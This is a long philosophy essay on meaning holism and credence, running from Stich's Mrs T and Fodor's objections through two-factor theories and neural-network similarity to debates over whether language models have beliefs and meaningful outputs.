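The best-known case for holism comes from Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs T, who had worked for Stich's family, was deeply shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. First she forgot recent events, then what a president did and who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated when asked what had happened to him, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was.

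Nearly everyone whom Stich asked thought that she clearly no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. Stich uses this judgement against theories on which the potential effects of an inner sentence determine which belief it is. Suppose that her illness erased her other inner sentences but left "McKinley was assassinated" and her ability to reason intact. If someone could restore the lost sentences, she would again infer that McKinley was dead. The remaining sentence has therefore kept all its potential effects, so these theories imply that she still has the belief. Stich concludes that our ordinary judgement about whether she has it depends on what else she actually believes.

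The case supports the first step of the argument for holism much better than it supports holism itself. Mrs T had forgotten the difference between the Senate and the House long before anyone would have denied that she believed McKinley was assassinated. Losing the connection between assassination and death seems to matter most. An atomist could reply that her inner word for assassination no longer meant anything, because the illness had cut its causal connection with assassinations. Or he could insist that she kept the belief and lost only the ability to explain it. The second reply is hard to accept, but it is consistent with Fodor's claim that a mind could have just one belief.

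Mrs T's case also shows why strength of belief and content need separate treatment. She gave her answer readily, and nothing in the conversation suggests that she doubted it. If we deny that she believed McKinley was assassinated, we can't say instead that she had a very high credence that he was. She could not have named a sensible price for one of de Finetti's tickets that paid out if McKinley had died by violence, because she no longer knew what dying was. Credence seems to require whatever understanding belief requires.

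Some of Stich's other cases are less clear. His eight-year-old son says that E = mc², and so does a physicist. Stich is strongly inclined to think that they have very different beliefs, although the boy could come to share the physicist's just by learning more physics. Stich also imagines future scientists who have a radically different theory of hydrogen but agree with us that the airship *Hindenburg* exploded because it was full of hydrogen. He finds that most people who haven't studied philosophy want to answer both yes and no when he asks whether the scientists share our belief.

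The boy may be completely sure of his belief even if he only "more or less" believes what the physicist believes. Jones and colleagues report that Fodor distinguished two meanings of "more or less believing". In one, John will "go to the wall" for a proposition to which Jane gives only provisional assent. In the other, a proposition is to a greater or lesser degree the content of someone's belief. Fodor considered the first idea fairly banal and objected to the second, so his objections do not apply to degrees of confidence.

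### Washington's teeth and President Fillmore

Many holists accept that no two people share exactly the same belief but say that similar beliefs are enough for psychology. Fodor quotes Gilbert Harman, who held that sameness of meaning is a kind of similarity and depends on how well one person's words translate into another's. For Harman, a good translation preserves certain aspects of how people use a word. Fodor replies that we then need to know when two people use a word in the same way. If a translation of "dog" has to be a word that implies "animal", for instance, then Harman has relied on sameness of implication to explain similarity of meaning.

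He develops this objection with an example about George Washington. You and I agree that Washington was the first American president and that he cut down a cherry tree, but you think he wore false teeth and I think he didn't. It is natural to say that our concepts of Washington are similar because we share most of our beliefs about him. If we literally share the belief that he was the first president, then some beliefs have exactly the same content in two minds, which holists wanted to avoid saying. If our beliefs about his presidency are only similar, we need to explain what makes them similar, just as we did for our concepts.

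Fodor uses another example to argue that probabilities don't explain what makes two people's concepts similar. Suppose that our concepts of a president are more similar the closer the probabilities we assign to propositions about presidents. We both assign a high probability to the propositions that Franklin Roosevelt was president, that the president commands the armed forces, and that presidents must be old enough to vote. You are almost certain that Millard Fillmore was president, but I have barely heard of him and put the probability at 0.07. We can compare these two probabilities only if we assign them to the same proposition. Fodor says that we differ "in the strengths of our beliefs, not in their contents".

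This passage does not argue that belief is all or nothing, though it is sometimes applied to that question. Fodor allows beliefs to have strengths and keeps those strengths separate from what the beliefs are about. He even describes someone with a credence of 0.07 that Fillmore was president as related by belief to that thought, although most people would say that such a person disbelieves it. He seems to be using "belief" loosely, so that it also covers low credence. This usage should not be treated as a considered theory, because Fodor is discussing a model of concepts that he rejects for other reasons.

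A footnote restates the case as a belief-first theorist would. You believe that the probability that presidents command the armed forces is 0.98, I believe that it is 0.95, and Bill believes that it is 0.7. Your concept of a president is then closer to mine than to Bill's. Fodor points out that this version also requires all three of us to have beliefs about the probability of the same proposition. His argument therefore applies whether the number is the strength of an attitude or part of its content. On either view, people can differ in their confidence only if there is something they are all more or less confident of.

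Fodor allows that similarity may be important in psychology, and even that every powerful generalisation might concern people with similar beliefs. He claims only that similarity of content depends on some contents being identical. Jones and colleagues compare having a certain belief with being an echidna. The further back we trace an echidna's ancestors, the less they resemble it, and no generation marks the beginning of the species, yet biologists can still generalise about echidnas. The comparison is a good answer to the demand for a sharp boundary. But a biologist can say which traits two animals share without already knowing whether they belong to the same species, and Fodor complains that nobody has given an equally independent description of what similar beliefs share.

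### What a change of content does to credence

Holism also makes it hard to say how a person changes her mind. Suppose someone stops believing that dogs are good pets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) explains that, for a holist, her words "dog" and "pet" have changed their meanings, so there is no single proposition that she used to think true and now thinks false. Disagreement between two people presents the same problem, because if one accepts a sentence and the other doesn't, they mean different things by it.

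This difficulty extends to credence, though what follows is an inference from Fodor's definitions and not an argument that he or his critics give. According to the usual rule for changing credences, called conditionalisation, a person who learns E and nothing else should adopt as her new credence in Q her old credence in Q on the supposition of E:

c₂(Q) = c₁(Q | E).

The rule compares credences held at two times, and it makes sense only if Q is the same proposition at both.

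Suppose Pia thinks there is an even chance that a weather front will arrive tomorrow. Her credence in rain is 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't, so her credence in rain is 0.5. She also thinks that a red sunset is three times as likely when no front is coming. If she saw one, her credence in a front would fall to 0.25, and her credence in rain would be

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.

Then she learns for certain that a front is coming. By the rule, her credence in rain should be 0.9. A red sunset was relevant to rain only as a sign that no front was coming, so now that she knows there is one, her credence is 0.9 whether or not the sunset is red.

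The colour of the sunset is therefore no longer an epistemic liaison of rain for Pia. On Fodor's definition of holism, the content of her thought "it will rain" has changed. Call the old content Q and the new one Q*. The rule assigns 0.9 to Q, but she no longer has any attitude to Q. Her attitude is now to Q*, and the rule can't assign a credence to Q* because she had no earlier credence in it. So the rule doesn't determine how confident she should now be.

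The same problem arises for outright belief. If learning about the front leads Pia to believe that it will rain, then what she now believes is not what she was previously undecided about. A principle that she should keep any belief that new evidence doesn't threaten would also have nothing to apply to, since the evidence changes the belief's content even if she still accepts the same sentence. Holism therefore gives us no reason to prefer either belief or credence. It also doesn't affect rules about a single moment, such as the rule that Pia's credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1, because those rules don't require content to stay the same over time.

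A holist might reply that Pia hasn't really changed her view of sunsets, because she still thinks a red one would be relevant if she didn't know about the front. Perhaps the whole pattern of how confident she would be given every possible body of evidence fixes content. In 1977, the philosopher Hartry Field gave a related account of part of a sentence's meaning. On his view, as Dietz describes it, a sentence has conditions under which it is true and also a "conceptual role", which is a constraint on what degrees of belief are reasonable.

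If the pattern includes what Pia would think given any evidence from the very beginning, then learning about the front doesn't alter it. For any further evidence X,

c₂(Q | X) = c₁(Q | X and E),

so all her new conditional credences were already part of the pattern. The rule then has a fixed proposition to work with. But Pia and her neighbour will still have different thoughts about rain if they would respond differently to any possible evidence. If she simply reconsiders how much a red sunset shows, without learning anything, the content of her thought changes after all. And this kind of holism loses the support of Mrs T. The distinction between the connections that a belief actually has and those it could have is the one that Stich used in discussing her. Losing her other beliefs need not have changed how she would respond if she regained them.

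Building content out of credences faces a further difficulty. Fodor's explanation of why thought is systematic requires the meanings of complex thoughts to come from the meanings of their parts. Fodor and Lepore objected that inferences don't combine in this way. People infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, but they don't infer this about pets or fish in general. Block replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the role of "pet" can include the inference "it weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish". Credences face the same objection in a simpler form. Anyone who understands "rain", "wind" and "and" understands "rain and wind", but Pia's credences in rain and in wind don't determine her credence in rain and wind together.

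### Laws that mention no particular belief

Senor and Block offer the holist a way to keep psychological laws without shared beliefs. A law can generalise about contents without naming any particular one. Senor's example is that if you want P, and believe that you can't have P unless Q, then other things being equal you will do what you can to bring about Q. Going to the shop for ice cream and going to the bakery for cake are both instances. The law applies to everyone even if no two people have exactly the same desire for ice cream. Block goes further and doubts whether statements about particular contents are laws. One such statement is that the belief that one is in immediate danger releases adrenaline. He compares it to the statement that large slippery rocks on mountaintops can damage cars on the roads below, which may be true, but a physicist would look for laws about masses and forces.

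This reply answers the complaint about different people well, but it works less well for changes over time. One of Senor's own examples of a law that names no content comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who reported that people often keep believing a theory after they discover that the evidence for it was false. Someone who makes this discovery no longer takes the evidence to support the theory, so the theory's epistemic liaisons have changed. On Fodor's version of holism, this change means that she no longer holds the same theory, so she has not kept believing it.

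Conditionalisation has the same structure. It applies to any Q and any E, so it mentions no particular content, but Q appears on both sides of the equation, at two different times. Senor's law about ice cream avoids the problem because P stands for something the person wants and thinks about at one moment. Both Nisbett and Ross's finding and the update rule require a content to stay the same while the evidence changes.

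### Reference and role

In two-factor theories, part of a thought's meaning stays the same when the thinker's other beliefs change. One factor is what the thought refers to in the world, which determines the conditions under which it is true. The other is the thought's role in the thinker's reasoning, and only this role is holistic. When Pia learns about the front, the role of her thought that it will rain tomorrow changes, but the thought is still true if it rains tomorrow and false if it doesn't.

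Philosophers have reasons for wanting both factors. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and doesn't want to marry his mother, although Jocasta is his mother. If only reference mattered, he would both want and not want the same thing. The reason for including reference comes from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O. A person on Earth and her twin reason about "water" in the same way, but she is thinking about H₂O and her twin is thinking about XYZ.

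Fodor objected that nothing in the theory makes the two factors agree. A thought might get the truth condition that dogs are animals from its causal connections with the world, and the truth condition that grass is purple from its role in reasoning. Senor replies that this misdescribes the theory. For Block, neither factor alone gives a thought its content. For Colin McGinn, content is a pair ⟨R, C⟩, where R is a truth condition, fixed by reference, and C is the thought's role in reasoning. The role contributes no truth condition, so the two factors cannot supply conflicting ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that the role could instead determine a function from the thinker's surroundings to a truth condition. The same role would then yield a thought about H₂O on Earth and about XYZ on Twin Earth.

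These replies remove the contradiction, but they don't explain why roles and references usually match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Fodor and Lepore's question of why something couldn't have the role of "water" and refer to the number four. A defender could say that people's reasoning about water develops through dealing with water, so they would rarely reason about a number as though it were a drink. That explains why mismatches are rare, though not why they couldn't happen.

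The theory also answers the dilemma about Washington. You and I can share the belief that he was the first president in the sense that our beliefs have the same truth condition, even if their roles differ. We can then count these shared beliefs to measure how similar the roles of our beliefs are. On this theory, similarity still requires something identical, as Fodor argued, but the identical part is reference, which does not depend on our other beliefs.

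Pia's old and new credences seem to concern the same truth condition. Betting supports this, since de Finetti's ticket pays 100 lire if it rains, whatever its buyer thinks about sunsets. But the Oedipus case is a problem for this view of credence too. After the wedding, Oedipus is certain that he is married to Jocasta and has almost no credence that he is married to his mother, though the two propositions have the same truth condition. If credences were attached to truth conditions alone, he would have a credence of 1 and a credence near 0 in the same thing, without having made any mistake in his reasoning. So credences must be distinguished by more than reference. If they are distinguished by the whole role of each thought, the original problem returns, because roles change with every new piece of evidence.

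Fodor's own theory fits this requirement well. In *Concepts*, he distinguishes thoughts with the same reference by their inner sentences. Someone can have different inner words for the Morning Star and the Evening Star, which can affect her thinking differently even though both refer to Venus. Oedipus similarly has different inner words for Jocasta and for his mother. If credences attach to inner sentences that have truth conditions, his two credences attach to different sentences. When Pia learns about the front, her sentence "it will rain" keeps its form and its truth condition, and only its strength changes, so the update rule applies without difficulty.

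Atomism has a problem of its own, which is to explain how an inner word gets its meaning without help from other words. Fodor's answer is that the word is causally connected to things in the world, as "cow" is to cows. But a horse on a dark night may also cause someone to think "cow", and the theory must explain why the word doesn't then mean "cow or horse on a dark night". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory has convincingly dealt with such errors, and it is doubtful that causal theories suit words such as "unless" and "quickly", which people don't use on their own to label things, as they do "cat". The word "likely" seems to belong with these. This is awkward for a follower of Fodor who takes the belief-first view, since on that view every credence involves an inner word for likelihood, and it is not clear what in the world would cause people to think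 that word.

### Meanings that survive small changes

Holists can also deny that every change in a person's beliefs changes what she means. Henry Jackman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, distinguishes a word's meaning from what determines it. All of Pia's beliefs about rain might help to determine what she means by "rain", but not every change in them would change that meaning. Similarly, every mark counts towards a student's final grade, but gaining or losing a mark or two usually doesn't change the grade. A holist reaches the view that Fodor attacked only by also assuming that each set of beliefs gives a different meaning. The arguments against atomism and molecularism don't establish that assumption.

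Block describes a suggestion by David Lewis that shows how this might work. Suppose that three inferences are closely connected with the meaning of "if". We can say that someone means "if" by a word when she accepts at least two of them. Two people who disagree about one inference can then mean the same thing. Block warns that more than one meaning might fit such a loose description.

On this moderate view, the update rule normally has a fixed proposition to work on. Pia's views about sunsets are only a small part of what she thinks about rain, and "it will rain" means the same after she learns about the front. Occasionally, new information might be important enough to change the meaning, as perhaps when scientists replace an old theory of hydrogen with a new one. It would not be surprising if the rule failed to apply then. Scientists adopting a radically new theory often have to work out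 probabilities afresh, because they had no credences in propositions they could not yet understand.

The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami instead proposes that only the beliefs relevant to a particular conversation determine what people mean in it. If someone offers me sugar with my coffee, our shared belief that sugar is sweet is relevant, but our different ideas about where it comes from are not. The proposal works less well for disagreements. When two people disagree, they don't share at least one relevant belief, so Bilgrami has to leave the disputed belief out of what determines their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we may need that belief to explain their behaviour. Leaving it out would still suit the update rule, which requires Q to mean the same before and after someone reconsiders it.

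One could also accept that meanings constantly change but say that the changes hardly matter. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, argues that holism in principle has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe, but can avoid them in practice. Block likewise points out that someone who first accepts and then rejects "Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon" has not rejected something utterly unrelated to what she accepted. He likens replacing "same meaning" with degrees of similarity to replacing belief with degrees of belief. Degrees of belief avoid the apparent contradiction in cases like the historian and her book, and he suggests that degrees of similarity could help with changes of mind in the same way. Block concedes that nobody has said exactly what the dimensions of similarity in meaning are.

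If small changes of meaning are harmless, Pia can treat Q* as Q and set her credence at 0.9. The approximation is probably good enough for one forecast. But as Harman said, similarity is not transitive, so A can be similar to B and B to C without A being similar to C. After years of small changes, her thought about rain might be quite unlike the one she started with, even though she never noticed a change. Her latest credence would then depend on a long series of approximations, and she could not check it against her original credences, because they would be about something else. Jackman's moderate holism avoids this problem as long as the later changes also don't affect the meaning.

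### Comparing networks by their geometry

The philosopher Paul Churchland tried to explain similarity of meaning in terms of the internal activity of neural networks, whether in brains or in computers. If a network has three internal units, we can represent its response to a stimulus as a point in space, with the units' activity levels as coordinates. A network with 50 units needs a space with 50 dimensions. On Churchland's view, concepts are positions or regions in such a space.

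Fodor raised the same objection as before. Suppose you think Richard Nixon was more of a crook than I do, so your concept of Nixon lies further along a dimension representing crookedness. We can compare the positions only if both spaces have a dimension that represents crookedness, which means we already share a concept. People's brains also differ in how many cells they have and how those cells are connected, so there is no obvious way to match one brain's dimensions with another's.

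Churchland answered that we should compare the distances between points and ignore the dimensions. Two maps of the same country can differ in scale and orientation, but we can still recognise the same arrangement of towns. Similarly, two networks might represent colours in similar ways if both place orange close to red and far from blue, even when no unit in one network corresponds to any unit in the other.

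In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published an experiment that tested this idea. They trained small artificial networks to categorise colours from measurements of the light that coloured samples reflect. The networks had different numbers of internal units, and some received the measurements in a different numerical code. After training, Laakso and Cottrell presented the same samples to each network and recorded its internal activity. For every pair of samples, they calculated the distance between the two patterns of activity. A set of 100 samples gives 4,950 distances, however many units the network has. They then checked whether pairs far apart in one network were also far apart in another. The activity patterns were arranged similarly across the networks, despite differences in the networks' construction and the form of their input.

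This improves on saying that similar concepts consist of similar beliefs, because it measures similarity without first identifying any belief or dimension that the networks share. It also shows that systems built differently can develop similar internal structures when they learn the same task. Researchers have since made related comparisons between much larger models.

But the method still depends on giving the networks the same samples. Laakso and Cottrell knew which points in the two networks corresponded because the same coloured sample had produced both. Without that information, a similar arrangement would not show that two networks were representing the same things, since three towns and three musical notes might have the same pattern of distances. So the experiment fits a two-factor theory better than the view that internal relations alone determine content, because the samples provide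 a shared reference and the distances show how similar the internal roles are.

Fodor could accept this and still say that the networks have the same content only because of the shared reference. The geometry would then show only that they process that content in similar ways. Similar geometry also doesn't imply similar confidence. Two networks could both place a reddish-orange sample between red and orange, and at the same distance from each, while the final stage of one gave "red" a probability of 0.9 and the final stage of the other gave it 0.6.

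## Arguments about whether language models can have beliefs at all

Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned to sort colours from measurements of light. A language model trained only on text processes the word "red" millions of times but never receives such measurements. It learns a great deal about how people write about red things, but this doesn't settle whether anything inside it is about red things. Even something inside it that is about red things may not be a belief.

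Researchers disagree widely about whether language models can have beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) find philosophers similarly divided. Some regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category mistake, some as a useful fiction, and others as literally true.

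Much of the disagreement comes from different theories of belief. Some, like Fodor's, require a believer to have inner sentences with the right causal links to the world. Others require inner words with the right links to one another, and still others require only the right tendencies to act.

### What a representation has to do

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models represent the world and whether the models are disposed to act in ways that beliefs and desires would explain. They conclude that models do represent the world, but leave the question about action open. The representations they have in mind are patterns of activity in the network as it processes a text, not the text it produces.

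On informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activity. In one experiment, a model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the model's activity, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

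A model might carry information that it never uses, so Goldstein and Levinstein add Fodor's condition that the state must help cause what the system does. Suppose a model is given "I ate these" and assigns "apples" a higher probability than "apple". A researcher can alter the activity that seems to mark "these" as plural. If "apple" then becomes likelier, the model was using that activity. When researchers altered the Othello model's record of the board, its moves changed as expected.

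Fodor also required inner states to cause one another in ways that make sense as reasoning, and the evidence for this is more mixed. One small network learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. It first memorised its examples, then developed a general method and lost the memorised answers. But some models that could use a fact in the form "A is B" failed with "B is A", although anyone with an inner sentence identifying the two should find that step trivial. The Othello model may also choose its moves by thousands of separate rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein still think that models meet the condition, but they accept that it comes in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some extent.

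According to structural theories, inner states represent things only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as on a map. In one test, researchers gave GPT-3, a text-only model, a few examples pairing reds with numerical colour codes. It could then match blues with their codes. Its colour words therefore seem to have been related to one another in roughly the right way before anyone connected them with the codes.

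The last condition concerns how a state came about. Some cells in a toad's visual system respond to small, dark, moving things, and toads have these cells because the cells helped earlier toads catch flies. According to teleosemantic theories, this history is why the cells' activity represents such things. Training similarly preserves the weights that predict text well. Unlike genes, the weights don't change at random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter.

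It is less clear what training selects for. Predicting the next token seems to reward keeping track of words, whether or not this involves keeping track of what they refer to. Millière and Buckner report a proposal by Mollo and Millière that the later phase of training gives internal states their content, because it favours states that help produce factually accurate answers. Models would then have states that are about the world, even without cameras or robot bodies. It would also mean that a state could acquire its content late in training while its place in the network stayed much the same, which a holist would find odd.

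### Links among words

Holism about content makes it easier to attribute beliefs to language models than Fodor's atomism does. From enough text, a model can learn how claims bear on one another, for example that dark clouds are a sign of rain and that people who expect rain carry umbrellas. If links like these give "rain" its content, a text-only model has much of what it needs to have beliefs about rain. But the model has had no direct causal contact with rain, so it lacks what it needs if the content comes from that contact.

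Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that links among words are not enough to learn what the words mean. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. The octopus may use the word "coconut" correctly, but it couldn't pick out a coconut.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this argument assumes that reference determines meaning. They give the example of "postage stamp". A country could have stamps made of clear glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody learned the word by considering all these cases, but we can recognise each of them as a stamp because we know that a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. "Perpetual motion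 machine" is also meaningful, although no such thing could exist. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that meaning comes mainly from a concept's role among other concepts. They treat reference as one part of that role that matters only for some words. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, much as people once lacked part of the concept of water because they didn't know that it was H₂O.

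"Meaning without reference in large language models" (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that models can learn conceptual roles, meaning how concepts relate to one another, from text because people's concepts shaped the text. Similarly, astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. Whether a particular model has learned these roles is an empirical question. It can't be answered from the model's architecture and training data, because the roles depend on how the model's internal states relate to one another.

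Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has acquired part of the role of "postage stamp" once it "finds it probable" that stamps are affixed to letters. Taken literally, that describes a credence in a proposition about stamps, so it can't explain how the model came to have thoughts about stamps. Fodor made the same point about our different credences that Fillmore was president. The model certainly assigns probabilities to tokens, but it may not assign them to propositions. A defender of their view would do better to describe the role as a pattern of causes and effects among internal states, without saying in advance what the states are about.

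Work on the distribution of words offers a more exact version of holism. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, start from the hypothesis that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. In their toy example, we count how often three words appear near "paws", "bark" and "wing":

- dog: 50, 77, 3
- cat: 48, 4, 2
- bird: 0, 10, 47

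Each row gives a point in a three-dimensional space. A standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two rows. It is 1 if their numbers are in the same proportions and 0 if the words share no surroundings. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" but only 0.06 for "bird" and "cat". Large language models also adjust each word's position to fit the passage it occurs in, though Grindrod and colleagues think the basic idea is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism, revised in October 2026, classifies such theories as holist.

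Models that represent a word's meaning by its relations to other words are open to Fodor's complaint that any change to the system changes every meaning in it. To test how serious this is, Grindrod and colleagues built a small model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, about 522,000 words long, and then added a Hemingway story of fewer than 1,500 words. The closest words to "glass" changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter", because the story is set in a café. The nine closest words to "know" stayed the same and in the same order, although nearly all their similarity scores changed slightly. A much larger model, built from Wikipedia articles, behaved similarly when the researchers added an encyclopedia of philosophy, with "atomism" shifting noticeably and "can" hardly at all.

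If a word's meaning depends on its closest relations and not on its exact position, it can stay the same through most new information. The rule for updating credences requires this stability. But Grindrod and colleagues write about the meanings of words in communication, and words can be close in this sense without playing the same role in reasoning. In the Wikipedia model, "must" is the second closest word to "can". The two words occur in similar sentences, but "you must leave" and "you can leave" have quite different consequences. A full language model can reflect this difference by continuing the two sentences differently.

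Holism is also a problem for anyone who wants to say that models believe what people believe. A model's links come from text by millions of writers who disagree with one another, so they won't match any one person's. The model and Pia could both believe that it will rain only on a more moderate version of holism.

Millière and Buckner also object that when Ned Block defended a conceptual-role theory in the 1980s, he had in mind roles that began with the senses and ended in action, and that a text-only model does not straightforwardly have either.

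### From texts to things

An atomist can accept that a model has learned all these links and still deny that it has thoughts about anything. Different things can stand in the same relations, as the three towns and the three musical notes do. On Fodor's view, a model can think about zebras only if it has an inner word that zebras cause.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a long causal chain connects zebras to the model. Zebras cause people to write about them, and the writing causes activity in the model. They add that a thing need not cause its representation. A falling barometer represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

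Fodor's theory has another condition, which is harder to meet. To allow for mistakes, he held that the wrong causes of a thought must depend on the right ones. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra", but only because zebras do. Zebras affect a text-only model only through words, so they would have had no effect on it if it had never responded to "zebra" and related words. But the word could have affected the model even if zebras had never existed, as "unicorn" does. The animal's effect depends on the word's effect, so by Fodor's test the model's state seems to be about a word.

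A defender could point out that light comes between a person and a zebra, yet nobody concludes that the person is thinking about light. One reason is that we get information about zebras by many routes, including different views, noises and photographs, and no single route is essential. A text-only model has fewer routes, but still more than one. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same internal features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. Many current models also process images, which gives them another source of information about zebras.

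Another reply is that models inherit reference from the people who wrote their training texts. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue for this with an example, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) retell in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, because she picked up his name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words can refer in the same way, because its training texts consist of words with "particular histories of meaningful use".

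Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this argument, thought that a person who picks up a name must also intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Philosophers have tried to explain how models could refer to things without this intention. Millière and Buckner report Steffen Koch's suggestion that a model's design serves the same purpose, because developers build the model to continue patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp argues that even people can pass on a name by repeating it mechanically.

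These proposals have trouble explaining how new names refer. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and invent a name for part of the picture, and no earlier use could give that name its reference. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald hold that a model's words mostly get their meaning from its training texts. They respond to this problem by allowing that models may have intentions, if attributing intentions to them best explains what they do.

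A sentence can inherit its reference from other text even if whatever produced it has no beliefs. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides because Carson's book is, but the photocopier has no beliefs about pesticides. If a model's sentences have meaning only in this way, we can't tell from them whether the model believes them.

### The argument from missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs lack even the meaning that a photocopied text has. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that models cannot have these intentions.

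Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window and says "a bat is stuck in the window". She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would call her statement false, though it would be true if "bat" had the meaning her listeners naturally give it. Her intention therefore helps determine what the word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any sound or mark could belong to many possible languages. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car if the speaker is using British English and about footwear if she is using Canadian English.

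They don't require the speaker to think about her intentions. She only needs separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, one of which explains why she spoke as she did. But they deny that models have anything similar. A model encodes "bat" the same way whichever meaning the writer intended, and it learns only which tokens tend to follow which. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences, so it has no indication that its data are language. When a model seems to speak to us, they say, we supply the meaning ourselves, as we would if an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell an English sentence.

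The point about encoding is correct only for the first step. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that each layer then updates a word's representation based on the words around it. By the later layers, "bat" can have one representation in a sentence about caves and another in a sentence about baseball. If this difference affects what the model writes next, the model has something close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Sita.

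The point about training is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". Developers train a model to predict tokens, but it doesn't follow that predicting tokens is all it does. Similarly, natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, but we still have thoughts about other things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to two kinds of theory on which a language model's words might refer to things. They answer causal-history theories by agreeing with Kripke that borrowing a name requires at least an implicit intention to defer to others. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose instead that a name refers to the main source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the main source for "Muhammad" might be the famous boxer, in which case a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the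 boxer.

One argument against conceptual-role theories uses the word "and", a case that should favour them. We can infer "A and B" from A together with B, and can infer either part from the whole. A model may follow these rules perfectly. But a switch that turns on a lamp only when two currents are flowing has the same structure, and it doesn't mean anything. The rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B already stand for things that can be true or false. This is a strong objection to the idea that structure alone is enough for meaning, but not to Piantadosi and Hill's weaker claim that structure supplies much of it.

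In their last argument, they imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours. They infer that a model's outputs are not sensitive to meaning. But a person and her twin on Putnam's Twin Earth are also alike internally, although they think about different liquids, and we don't conclude that neither of them means anything.

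A model could have beliefs even if its outputs were meaningless. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a model to a person who reads French sentences aloud without knowing any French. She may mean nothing by the words, but she still has many beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about meaning therefore adds nothing to the case against belief, which depends on their premise that models have no states of the right kind. They explain an implicit intention as a thought that produces what a speaker says, so the premise depends on whether models have thoughts.

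### Representing and acting

A system can represent a claim without believing it. For example, a model that processes a novel or a list of common myths must represent many claims that it would deny if asked. On Fodor's theory, something has to distinguish the sentences in the belief box from the other sentences a system represents. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might internally mark claims as true or false and use those marks in producing text, but they regard the evidence for this as unsettled.

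Interpretationism, a relative of dispositionalism associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Beliefs and desires have to be attributed together, because the same action can result from different beliefs if the desires differ too. So on this view, a language model that has beliefs must also have desires, and must act on both.

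Chatbots mostly produce text, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why a person whose whole life took place in text could not have beliefs. They also point to behaviour that looks purposeful. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. ChatGPT running on GPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals if it had earlier played the other role. Models that write software now work through long tasks, running tests and changing their plans when something fails. It is natural to describe them as believing that a fault lies in a certain file.

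Against this, Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user sets the goals and that each session starts afresh. Neither point seems decisive. Employees also work towards goals set by someone else. A person with severe amnesia still has beliefs, and some chatbots now carry notes from one conversation to the next.

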